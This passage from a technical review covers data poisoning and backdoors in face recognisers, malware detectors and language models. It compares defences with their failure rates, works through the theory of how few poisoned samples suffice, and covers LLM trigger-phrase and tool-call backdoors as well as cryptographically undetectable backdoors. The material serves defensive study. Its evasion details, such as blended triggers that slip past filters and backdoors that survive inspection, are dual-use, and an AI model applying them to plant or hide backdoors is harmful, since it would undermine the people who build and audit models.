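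Face poisoning may also be genuinely rare, because criminals have had easier methods. ATLAS describes two people who, from 2018 onwards, used videos made from still photographs to fool the face check of a Shanghai tax service, and fraudulently collected $77 million. Another man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences with stolen names, then wore the same wig for the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. The face recogniser correctly matched two pictures of the same man. Because he had supplied a false reference, he needed neither a trigger nor access to any training set.

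## Tests of defences and of checks on data sources

A builder usually has to look for poisoned data without knowing the trigger, the target or whether an attack has happened. The builder can filter the data before training, inspect or repair the finished model, retrain it, or restrict who may supply data. Researchers have tested filters, inspections and repairs against many of the attacks described above, but they have hardly tested restrictions on suppliers.

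### Filtering the training set

The simplest check is to count the photographs under each name. Chen and colleagues rejected it because the clean YouTube Faces data was already so uneven that extra photographs under one name would not stand out. They then tried an outlier filter, which averages all the training images and discards the 5 percent furthest from that average, nearly 30,000 photographs in this set. The filter removed none of the poisoned images, whether noisy copies of a single picture or faces with faded glasses.

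A made-up example shows why. Suppose a pixel typically differs from the average by 50 brightness steps, and faded glasses shift a tenth of the pixels by 20 steps, some up and some down. The average squared difference per pixel then rises by about 1.6 percent, from 2,500 to about 2,540. Ordinary changes in lighting and pose change it far more.

Severi and colleagues had better results with Windows malware, but only against some triggers. They gave the builder a head start by examining only the 32 most influential features, on the assumption that the attacker would choose the trigger from these. They tested three filters on the files labelled harmless:

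- Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the files' feature vectors φ(x) vary most, scores each file by its squared distance from the average along v, and discards the 15 percent with the highest scores.
- HDBSCAN groups similar files together. Poisoned files share the trigger's values, so they should form an unusually tight group.
- Isolation forest splits the files at random values of random features until each file is alone. Its score is s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c), where h(x) is the average number of splits it takes to isolate file x and c is the number expected for a typical file. If c is 10, a file isolated after four splits scores 0.76 and one isolated after twelve scores 0.44. High scores are suspicious.

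The table shows the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and a trigger limited to the 17 editable features.

| Trigger values | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Files labelled harmless removed | Triggered malware caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59% → 71% |
| Rarest | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59% → 74% |
| Rarest | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% → 99% |
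| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83% → 79% |
| Blended | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% → 84% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% → 84% |

The fourth column probably includes the poisoned files, because the spectral filter's total is exactly 15 percent of the 300,000 harmless files however many poisoned ones it finds. If so, isolation forest removed all the rare-value poison along with about 5,000 genuine files, a loss that a builder could easily accept. HDBSCAN removed more than a third of the harmless data and still missed many poisoned files.

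Isolation forest depended on having the features narrowed down in advance. With all the features, it detected only about 1 percent of the poisoned Windows files, 12.5 percent of the poisoned PDF documents and none of the poisoned Android apps.

Blended triggers evade detection because many real programs have the same values, so no single value is rare enough to isolate the file quickly. The poisoned files form a dense group, but so do many kinds of ordinary software. However, blending the trigger also weakens the backdoor.

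Small changes in the last column don't mean much, because training the same network again probably shifts such figures by several points. On the neural network, spectral signatures raised the detection of malware with a blended trigger from 85 to 97 percent after removing only 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, while isolation forest lowered it to 80 percent.

Utomo and colleagues later showed that an attacker can avoid the filter without weakening the attack as much. They poisoned harmless programs that resemble malware, set isolation forest to discard 2 percent of the data, and counted how many poisoned files it found.

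| Trigger values | Poison found, EMBER 2018 | Attack success | Poison found, EMBER2024 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Severi and colleagues' blended values | 0% | 87% | 3% | 72% |
| High, near the top of the usual range | 6% | 94% | 29% | 93% |
| Little influence, and found together in real files | 1% | 79% | 10% | 99% |

The success rates must come from detectors trained on unfiltered data, since a detector could not have learned a trigger if the filter had removed all the poison. The filter would therefore probably have stopped the attack that used the rarest values, but it would have left nine-tenths of the poison in the newer dataset for the values in the last row. HDBSCAN did somewhat better on the last two rows, finding 27 to 44 percent of the poison, and spectral signatures found 1 to 10 percent. The study does not report how many harmless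 files the filters discarded.

False labels are even harder to filter when the files look normal. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six defences against Bi-Iocane, their method for making antivirus engines mislabel files. Five discarded the most suspicious 5 percent of each class. The poison made up 3.7 percent of the training set, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it.

| Defence | Attack success, labels from 13 engines | Attack success, labels from Microsoft Defender |
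|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 97.92% |
| Spectral signatures | 86.67% | 93.13% |
| Sphere and slab filtering | 86.19% | 90.42% |
| Beatrix | 83.10% | 88.75% |
| Loss-based filtering | 82.14% | 88.54% |
| SCAn | 84.29% | 92.50% |
| DPA | 86.38% | 88.88% |

(These averages differ by up to two points from the averages of the individual detectors' results. For loss-based filtering with 13 engines, the eight results average 82.9 percent.)

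Loss-based filtering discards files that the model fits poorly, on the theory that mislabelled files are harder to fit. It worked best on a detector that turns programs into pictures, where it cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 55 percent. But a model can learn 100 near-copies of one program, all with the same false label, as easily as a genuine group of files, because each copy reinforces the label on the others.

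DPA splits the training set into parts, trains a detector on each part and takes a majority vote. With five parts and 100 copies per target, each detector would see about 20 copies, which is enough to mislead many detectors. DPA can give a mathematical guarantee, but only against far fewer poisoned samples than this.

### Inspecting the trained model

A builder who can't find the poisoned examples in a training set may still be able to detect signs of them in the trained model. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences of this kind on face classifiers with a quarter of the training set poisoned, and all four performed poorly.

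Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the model give a particular name to anyone. If one name needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The method compares the sizes with

score = |s − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where s is the size of the change for one name and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. A score above 2 counts as a detection. In a made-up example with a median of 100 pixels and a MAD of 20, a trigger of 35 pixels scores 2.2 and raises an alarm, while one of 70 pixels scores 1.0 and does not. Large objects on the face would therefore tend to escape.

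Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine the model's internal responses to the training photographs. Activation clustering divides the responses into groups, and spectral signatures looks for outliers among them. STRIP runs when the model is in use, and blends each new photograph with several clean ones. If the model's answer never changes, something in the photograph may be overriding the face. The table shows what share of the backdoored models Neural Cleanse detected, and what share of the photographs containing the object each of the other methods found.

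| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation clustering flagged between 58 and 74 percent of the clean photographs, a higher rate than for the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures found over 40 percent of the poison, but when the team removed the flagged photographs and retrained the model, the attack's success rate fell by less than two percentage points. More than half of the poison remained, and the attack can work with less than a quarter of the training set poisoned. STRIP missed most of the triggers even though the team allowed it to reject 5 percent of clean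 photographs. When STRIP blends a photograph with another, a real object used as a trigger fades into the picture, so the model's prediction changes just as it would for an ordinary face.

These defences work less well against sunglasses and bandanas because such objects are part of the normal variation in faces. Wenger and colleagues found that photographs with the objects activated many of the same parts of the network as clean photographs. The defences had worked on artificial patterns pasted into images, which a network processes more distinctively.

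Inspection is also difficult for malware detectors. Neural Cleanse compares one name with many others, but a malware detector has only two possible answers. Another method, MNTD, trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, then trains another model to tell them apart. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports that MNTD scored up to 0.919 against the attack by Severi and colleagues but below 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle, the backdoor that protects a single malware family. The score is the chance that MNTD rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

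*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes TrueBiometric, a method that looks for triggers in the photographs instead of the model. Five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, vote on whether a face image contains a trigger such as make-up, a hat or glasses. If most of them detect one, the software makes small, calculated changes to the image until the face recogniser no longer mistakes the person for the victim. The builder can keep the corrected photograph for training, and the system repeats the check at login.

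Wahida and colleagues report that the method detected and corrected every poisoned image in tests on three datasets, without reducing accuracy on clean images. Voting should help if the models make different mistakes. If each were wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But such models often learn from similar web data, so they may misclassify the same images.

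A perfect result is also surprising because the trigger can be an ordinary pair of glasses, which many genuine users wear. The correction step is meant to let wrongly flagged users through, so the method's value in practice depends on how reliably that step works. The method is designed to identify a person from a list, not to verify a single user as a phone does. Screening 600,000 photographs would take three million model calls, which a company could manage but would be unlikely to repeat for every experiment.

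### Repairing a malware detector

Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from a trained neural network without finding the poisoned files. They started from the observation that adding the trigger to malware changes a clean detector's response very little but a backdoored detector's response a lot.

The repair has two stages. The builder trains a fresh network on trusted data to classify files correctly, while also making the averages and variances of its internal responses match those of the suspect network. The parts that receive the largest corrections during this training are probably the ones that carry the backdoor. The builder then adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it further on the trusted data. On every second pass, the suspected parts move in the wrong direction on purpose:

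θ ← θ − η · m · ∂L/∂θ

where θ stands for the network's internal numbers, η is the step size, L is the training error, and m is −1 for the suspected parts and 1 for the rest.

The table shows results for a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, with 10 percent of the training data held back as trusted data. Ordinary further training uses the same data without the two special stages.

| Data and attack | Measure | Backdoored | Ordinary further training | After PBP |
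|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, any malware | Attack success | 98.79% | 99.54% | 15.44% |
| EMBER, any malware | Clean accuracy | 98.94% | 99.06% | 96.52% |
| Android, one family | Attack success | 99.90% | 100% | 13.26% |
| Android, one family | Clean accuracy | 98.56% | 98.67% | 96.88% |

In their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in the attack's success rate from 100 percent to almost zero. That fits only the best Android results, such as 0.89 percent when the attacker had poisoned 5 percent of the data. On EMBER, the rate never fell below 15 percent.

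The EMBER result is also hard to interpret as a repair. *PBP* notes that a detector trained on clean data already misses nearly 90 percent of the malware carrying this trigger. Much of the attack is therefore ordinary evasion, as Severi and colleagues' own figures had suggested it might be. A repaired detector that misses only 15 percent has become more likely than the clean one to flag any program close to the trigger, including harmless ones.

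The loss of accuracy is serious for an antivirus product. Errors on ordinary EMBER files rose from 1.06 to 3.48 percent, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the increase to harmless programs that the detector now flags. Half of the test files are harmless, so if all the extra errors are false alarms, the false-alarm rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A detector used on millions of computers has to keep that rate nearer 0.1 percent. On the Android data, 20 more rounds of training recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising it from 96.88 to 97.65 percent, and lowered attack success to 8.25 percent.

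The repair needs trusted files, but fewer than a thousand were enough in the Android tests. Nguyen and colleagues did not study what happens if the attacker has poisoned those files too. The method also relies on the internal responses of a neural network, so it can't repair detectors built from decision trees, such as LightGBM.

### Does retraining remove a backdoor?

Many builders update their models regularly, and new clean data might gradually erase an old backdoor. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, using two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of objects. They poisoned 10 percent of the data once, either in the original training set or in the first update, and updated the models 15 times. To imitate data that changes over time, they rotated the digits by four more degrees at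 each update and gradually shifted the colours of the objects.

Li and colleagues measured how many clean updates a backdoor survived with a success rate above 50 percent. All three attacks they tried, including Chen and colleagues' blended pattern, faded over time. Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those added in an update, and conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones. Backdoors faded faster when the data changed faster. Adding more poison helped a backdoor survive up to a point, but beyond that the backdoor disappeared sooner, and they could not fully explain why.

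The size of the training steps mattered most. Raising the learning rate, which sets the step size, from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors immediately but reduced accuracy after 15 updates from 99 to 91 percent on digits and from 92 to 60 percent on objects. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero during each update avoided most of this loss. It usually removed the backdoor in one update and kept accuracy at 99 percent on digits and 91 percent on objects. The schedule takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying.

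The result may not carry over to malware detectors. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the EMBER backdoor still succeeded over 99 percent of the time after ordinary further training on clean files. Those files came from the same collection as the original training data, so training on them may have changed the network very little. Neither study tested the rising and falling schedule on malware.

Li and colleagues confirmed that attackers can keep a backdoor working if their poisoned files make up enough of every update. This threat is realistic for a malware detector, which constantly needs new files, but less so for a face recogniser trained on a fixed collection.

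Partial forgetting may even help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to detect. Before any update, Neural Cleanse gave the three kinds of backdoored model average scores between 2.4 and 3.4, all above its alarm threshold of 2. After one clean update, the scores fell to between 0.9 and 1.5. The method searches for a trigger that works almost every time, so it can miss one that has weakened but still works often enough to be useful. Lowering the required success rate made it flag clean models as well. A builder who plans to inspect a model should therefore do so before updating it.

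### Using a better network on the same photographs

Privacy tools test retraining in a different setting, where people poison data to protect themselves and the company collecting it tries to resist. Fawkes and LowKey slightly alter a person's photographs before they go online, so that a recogniser trained on them will fail on unaltered pictures of that person.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey on about 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. WebFace, an older network, misidentified unprotected people in 8 percent of test pictures and people who had altered their photographs in 55 to 77 percent. The April 2021 update of Fawkes raised the error rate to 100 percent on the network it was designed against, but it failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed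 against a recogniser built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey.

A company therefore doesn't need to know anything about the alterations. It can keep the photographs and wait for a better network, and the person who posted them can't change the copies the company has collected. When a person altered half of their pictures with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate was only 6 percent, even on the network the new version was designed to defeat. A single unaltered picture online also greatly weakened the protection.

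Companies can act sooner if they have access to the tool used to alter the photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran other people's photographs through two such tools, Fawkes and LowKey, and trained the WebFace model to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. The error rate for people who had altered their photographs was then no higher than for anyone else. A separate detector, trained on pictures of 25 people and tested on 20 others, found 99.8 percent of the altered photographs, and 99.8 percent of the photographs it flagged were altered.

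The team used MagFace for most pictures and the robust network only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2 percent of clean images. On ordinary faces, the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

These results are encouraging for a builder whose attacker relies on tiny changes fitted to known networks, as Dao and colleagues' clean-label attack does. They are much less reassuring about photographs of strangers in red glasses labelled with the finance director's name. Any network that learns from those labels can learn to identify anyone in red glasses as the director, and Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses worked on all three networks they tried.

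Timing also gives an intruder who poisons a malware detector an advantage that the user of a face-privacy tool lacks. The privacy tool has to work for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, whereas the intruder may need a backdoor to work only once before the next retraining. The detector's builder is also unlikely to get a copy of the intruder's software to test defences against.

### Controlling where data comes from

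Source controls are meant to keep poison out of the training set or limit how much one person can add. Most of the evidence for them is indirect. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend several controls against false antivirus labels but leave testing them to future work.

One recommendation is to record where each file came from and to separate public submissions from trusted collections. This would help against the altered harmless programs in the VirusTotal test, because the detector's builder could compare each one with the developer's original. It would not show whether an unfamiliar program from an unknown developer is safe. Nor can it expose a dishonest employee who submits photographs through the approved route.

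Independent relabelling means checking a label against evidence that the attacker did not influence. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest running a file in a sandbox or having an analyst examine it when the antivirus engines disagree, the number of detections is near the threshold, or the verdict changes suddenly. Those conditions would miss many of the poisoned files they created. The altered harmless programs averaged 26 detections, far above the usual thresholds of five or ten, and a newly created file has no earlier verdict that could change. The builder would also have to check a random sample of confident labels.

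For faces, a builder could use a separately trained recogniser to check whether each photograph matches the others under the same name. This should expose most of the photographs of strangers that Chen and colleagues labelled with the victim's name, since the embeddings of different people's faces are normally far apart. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wenger and colleagues tried this. The check would not stop clean-label attacks, in which the face does belong to the named person, and sunglasses or a mask would make it less reliable. For malware, relabelling similarly does nothing against backdoors that use correctly labelled harmless programs.

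A vetted subset of the data lets the builder check the rest against it, and repair methods such as PBP depend on one. It does not protect the model by itself, since Chen and colleagues' attacks still worked on VGG-Face even though most of that model had been trained only on clean photographs.

Yang, Wang and colleagues varied the number of copies per target, so their results indicate how well a limit on near-copies would work. With labels from 13 engines, the average success rate was 92 percent for 100 copies and 56 percent for five. A rule that kept at most five similar files would therefore have lowered the success rate considerably, but more than half of the attacks would still have worked. The rule would also discard genuine versions of popular programs, and an attacker could make the copies less alike to get around it.

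By the same reasoning, a limit on photographs per name would probably work well against the backdoor in face embeddings that Le Roux and colleagues tested. In a training set of 5.2 million photographs, a limit of 200 per name would keep the poisoning ratio for one name below 0.00004, and the attack almost completely failed at 0.0001. But a limit of 200 is far too high to stop the classifier attacks, which needed as few as five photographs.

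Limits per contributor have a similar weakness. If a malware backdoor needs 6,000 files and each account may supply 100, the attacker has to open 60 accounts. This is inconvenient and may leave traces, but it is still possible on a service that accepts files from anyone. The 100 copies used against a single program would need only one account.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, describes cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting or repairing the model as defences against backdoors. For targeted poisoning, which it describes as especially hard to prevent, it recommends access controls, checks on the data, and records of the data's origin and integrity. The experiments above tested the backdoor defences, and each failed against some realistic triggers.

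In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that concentrates on how data reaches the builder. It recommends using reliable sources, recording provenance, hashing data to detect changes, digitally signing approved revisions, and restricting access.

Signatures, access controls and provenance records address the weakness that Carlini and colleagues exploited when they bought expired web addresses. These controls protect data from tampering after someone has approved it, but they do not protect against samples poisoned before then. None of the experiments described here measured how much the controls reduce an attack's success rate.

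Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It does not prescribe a filter, a maximum poisoning ratio or a test. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

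Many of the systems in these experiments fall outside that list. Annex III excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary malware detector would not normally be high-risk on that basis.

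## What theory says about small numbers of poisoned samples

Even if filters and inspections find nothing, a builder does not know how many poisoned samples may be in the training set. Theory explains why a few can be enough for an attack to succeed. For one training method, it also gives a number of inserted samples that provably cannot change a particular prediction.

### Why a few samples can be enough

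Training lowers a model's error on all of its examples, including the rare ones. Suppose m poisoned examples carry a trigger and the attacker's label, while h honest examples carry the same trigger and other labels. If the model can recognise the trigger, its training error on these examples is

−m·ln p − h·ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The error is lowest when

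p = m ÷ (m + h)

The size of the training set does not appear in this formula. With 57 poisoned photographs of purple sunglasses and no correctly labeled ones, the best value of p is 1, whether the set contains a thousand other photographs or 600,000. Ten correctly labeled photographs of other people in the same sunglasses would lower it to 57 ÷ 67, or 85 percent, almost exactly the threshold below which Chen and colleagues' system rejected an answer. Wenger and colleagues saw a similar effect when three volunteers' ordinary glasses kept the backdoor from responding to most other sunglasses. The result depends on the mix of labels among examples that resemble the trigger, and an attacker can dominate that small group with very little data.

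In practice, networks do not always reach the best fit. Wenger and colleagues' networks made little use of earrings at the edge of the face, and MalConv mostly failed to learn a random mark on harmless files that it already classified correctly. An example with a false label is harder to fit without learning the trigger, so attackers who can set labels often need fewer samples.

### The main cases side by side

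The attack worked more than half the time in every row of the table except the last. The affected class is the person whose name the attacker uses, for face recognition, or all the files labelled harmless or malicious, for malware detectors. The figures for faces assume a target with an average number of photographs.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Share of whole set | Share of affected class | False labels |
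|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, copies of one photograph | 5 | 0.0008% | 1% | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, pasted glasses | 57 | 0.01% | 11% | Yes |
| Wenger and colleagues, real objects | about 143 | 25% | 77% | Yes |
| Le Roux and colleagues, patch in face embeddings | about 2,600 | 0.05% | 98% | Yes |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, one malware family | about 100 | 0.1% | at least 0.1% | No |
| Severi and colleagues, any malware with the trigger | 6,000 | 1% | 2% | No |
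| Lan and colleagues, TikTok flagged as malware | 5 | 0.015% | 0.03% | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, one program, Bi-Iocane | 100 | 0.06% | at least 0.06% | Yes |
| Lan and colleagues, general loss of detection | about 3,300 | 10% | 17% | Yes |

No single column predicts success. The poisoned share of the training set varies about 30,000-fold, and the number of poisoned samples varies 1,200-fold. The number needed seems to depend more on how many different inputs the attacker wants to affect. Five samples can be enough to target a single photograph or app, but a trigger that works on any malware took thousands of files, as did a general loss of detection. The embedding attack also needs many samples because it has to work on people the network has never seen.

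### Does the count or the ratio decide?

Most of these experiments kept the training set at one size, so the number of poisoned samples and the poisoning ratio rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two more carefully in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase.

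Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion.

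Souly and colleagues then resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning ratio from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Putting many of them in the same training batch made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive corrections to learn a backdoor, so examples that share a correction are partly wasted.

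Later work supports the finding but not the number 250. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make a language model issue a hidden command to an outside tool, and varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data across 161 training runs. No backdoor reached a 90 percent success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 would have been 49 percent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and had no steady relationship with the poisoned share of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) includes a test on images of handwritten digits, which is closer to face recognition. It also found a minimum number of poisoned examples that stayed the same regardless of the amount of clean data. Clean digits even helped the attacker, because the model learned from them to misbehave only when the trigger was present.

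These results don't transfer automatically to faces or files. Ordinary text would rarely contain a trigger phrase invented for an experiment, but honest photographs contain sunglasses and bandanas, and malware may share some of the attacker's file attributes. If a fraction r of N honest examples carry the trigger with a different label, then h = r·N in the formula above. For the attacker to reach a probability of at least s,

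m ≥ r·N·s ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose one clean photograph in 100,000 shows the trigger, and the attacker needs 85% of the photographs showing it to be poisoned (s = 0.85). In a set of 600,000 clean photographs, 34 poisoned samples are enough. In a set of 60 million, the attacker needs 3,400, the same proportion of the set. On this simplified account, success depends on the number of poisoned samples if the trigger never occurs naturally, and on their proportion of the training set if it does.

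The effect of a few poisoned samples also depends on the training schedule. Language models typically process most documents only once or a few times, whereas Chen and colleagues' network made 450 passes through its data and drew 90 images per person in each pass. Adding genuine photographs of the target would have made the network process the poison less often, because fewer of the 90 images drawn for that person would have been poisoned, but adding photographs of other people would have made no difference.

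The direct evidence from face recognition suggests, but does not establish, that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the poisoning ratio. Wenger and colleagues used about 2.5 times as many poisoned samples as Chen and colleagues did for pasted glasses, at a ratio some 2,600 times higher, so the counts are much closer than the ratios. However, the two studies used different networks and triggers. Wenger and colleagues' test with 65 unpoisoned public figures gave mixed results, since sunglasses worked as well as before but white tape did much worse. Le Roux and colleagues' embedding attack failed when they lowered the poisoning ratio, but this also reduced the number of poisoned photographs, so either change could explain the failure. None of the malware experiments described above kept the number of poisoned files fixed while enlarging the clean set.

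### The classical limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li asked in 1993 how much corruption any learning method could withstand. In their model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary replaces it with any example and any label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates their theorem: no method can guarantee an error rate below ε if

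η ≥ ε ÷ (1 + ε)

A case with two kinds of input shows why. Suppose a fraction ε of files belong to a rare kind, and the builder does not know whether that kind is harmless or malicious. Honest, correctly labelled examples of this kind make up a fraction (1 − η)·ε of the training data. The adversary adds examples of the same kind with the opposite label, which make up a fraction η. When the two fractions are equal, the data looks the same whichever label is true, so the builder can only guess. Solving η = (1 − η)·ε for η gives the formula η = ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1 percent, the adversary needs 0.99 percent of the data.

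An adversary who controls a share η of the training data can force an error of about η ÷ (1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) notes that this is the lowest error a method can guarantee if its finished model always gives the same answer to the same input. A method that answers partly at random can get close to half that error. For simple families of models, choosing the model that best fits the data keeps the error close to η ÷ (1 − η). Large neural networks have no such guarantee, because they can fit almost any data.

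The theorem limits the increase in average error on ordinary inputs. When 57 of 600,000 photographs are poisoned, or 0.0095 percent, that average can rise by only about the same amount. But a model can still be wrong about every input that contains the trigger, with almost no increase in its average error on ordinary inputs.

### A guarantee by majority vote

A builder worried about triggers needs a guarantee for individual answers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to get one from DPA, the voting defence that only slightly weakened Bi-Iocane. A hash function turns each training example into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k determines which of k parts the example joins. The builder trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Because the hash depends only on the example itself, adding an example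 cannot move any other example to a different part. The added example can therefore change only one model, and at most one vote on each input.

If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of inserted or deleted examples is at most

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2, rounded down

The gap in votes between the winner and the runner-up is divided by two because a vote that moves from one to the other narrows the gap by two. The rule for breaking ties can lower the result by one. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, the answer is safe against about 20 insertions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

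The builder can calculate ρ without a clean training set. If the set contains no more than ρ inserted samples, the models would have given the same answer without them. This guarantee covers any kind of poison, including types nobody has invented yet, but the answer may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images in a standard set of handwritten digits against more than 500 insertions into the training set. The number was nine for small colour pictures of objects and 20 for traffic signs, which had 43 classes with about 1,000 examples each.

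The glasses attack on face recognition used 57 samples. To certify an answer against 57 insertions, the builder needs a margin of 114 votes, which requires at least 114 models even if they all agree. Each would learn from about 5,260 of the 600,000 photographs, or four per person. That may be enough if every model starts from a trusted pre-trained network and learns only a last layer, but it is far too little to train a network from scratch. Assuming unanimity is also optimistic. If a fifth of the models voted for the same wrong name, the builder would need 190 models with about 3,160 photographs each.

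Severi and colleagues' attack with 6,000 files is far too large for the method. Certifying against it would take at least 12,000 unanimous models, each trained on 50 files described by 2,351 features, and a customer's computer would have to run all of them on every new program. Even 1,500 poisoned files would require 3,000 models with 200 files each. But ten unanimous models would protect an answer from the five copies of TikTok, and each could learn from more than 3,000 apps. The method is therefore most useful against attacks on a single app or picture.

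Levine and Feizi also offer a version of their defence against attackers who can change labels but not examples. Each model learns from all the examples without labels, plus the labels in its own part of the data. This raised the certified number for the object pictures from nine to over 300. It would suit a builder who collects trustworthy files and buys the labels. It does not cover Bi-Iocane or AndroVenom, where the attacker adds new files as well as causing the false labels.

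*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against a backdoor trigger only if the trigger would not have worked on an unpoisoned model. Otherwise, the certificate confirms only that poisoning did not cause the wrong answer. This matters for malware because, in *PBP*, one of Severi and colleagues' triggers also worked on the clean detector.

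*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to answer accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N ÷ n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for further improvement.

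The conjecture also implies that extra clean data can increase the number of poisoned samples a defense can tolerate. If a face classifier needs ten photographs of each of 1,283 people, or 12,830 in all, a set of 600,000 is enough to train 46 such classifiers, which can certify predictions against at most 23 insertions. Ten times as much data would be enough for 467 classifiers and 233 insertions. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, more clean data did not make the poison less effective, because a single model learned from all of it. Dividing the data among classifiers that vote does give more protection as the set grows, but each classifier is much weaker than a single model trained on all the data.

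### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier who trains the model can attack it in ways that someone who only contributes data cannot. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide a backdoor in the classifier.

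Their first construction works on any classifier h. It relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with a matching public key can check. With the two possible answers written as +1 and −1, the backdoored model is

h′(x) = −h(x) if x carries a valid signature, and h′(x) = h(x) otherwise

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so no practical amount of test data would help. Even someone who has seen backdoored inputs cannot make a new one. The proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who examined the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures. The construction seems better suited to files than to faces, because a file can carry an exact code that a camera would probably blur.

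The second construction withstands inspection of the whole model and its training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple kinds of model. One kind, random Fourier features, compares each input with many randomly chosen wave patterns and learns how much weight to give each comparison. The dishonest company follows the training procedure on the customer's data but draws the patterns from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Detecting that regularity would mean solving continuous learning with errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar backdoor for neural networks with one hidden layer is undetectable if nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

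Customers can guard against this by supplying the random numbers themselves and requiring proof that the company used them, though doing so is difficult if they hired the company for its expertise as well as its computers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive further training.

### Does recent cryptography weaken these proofs?

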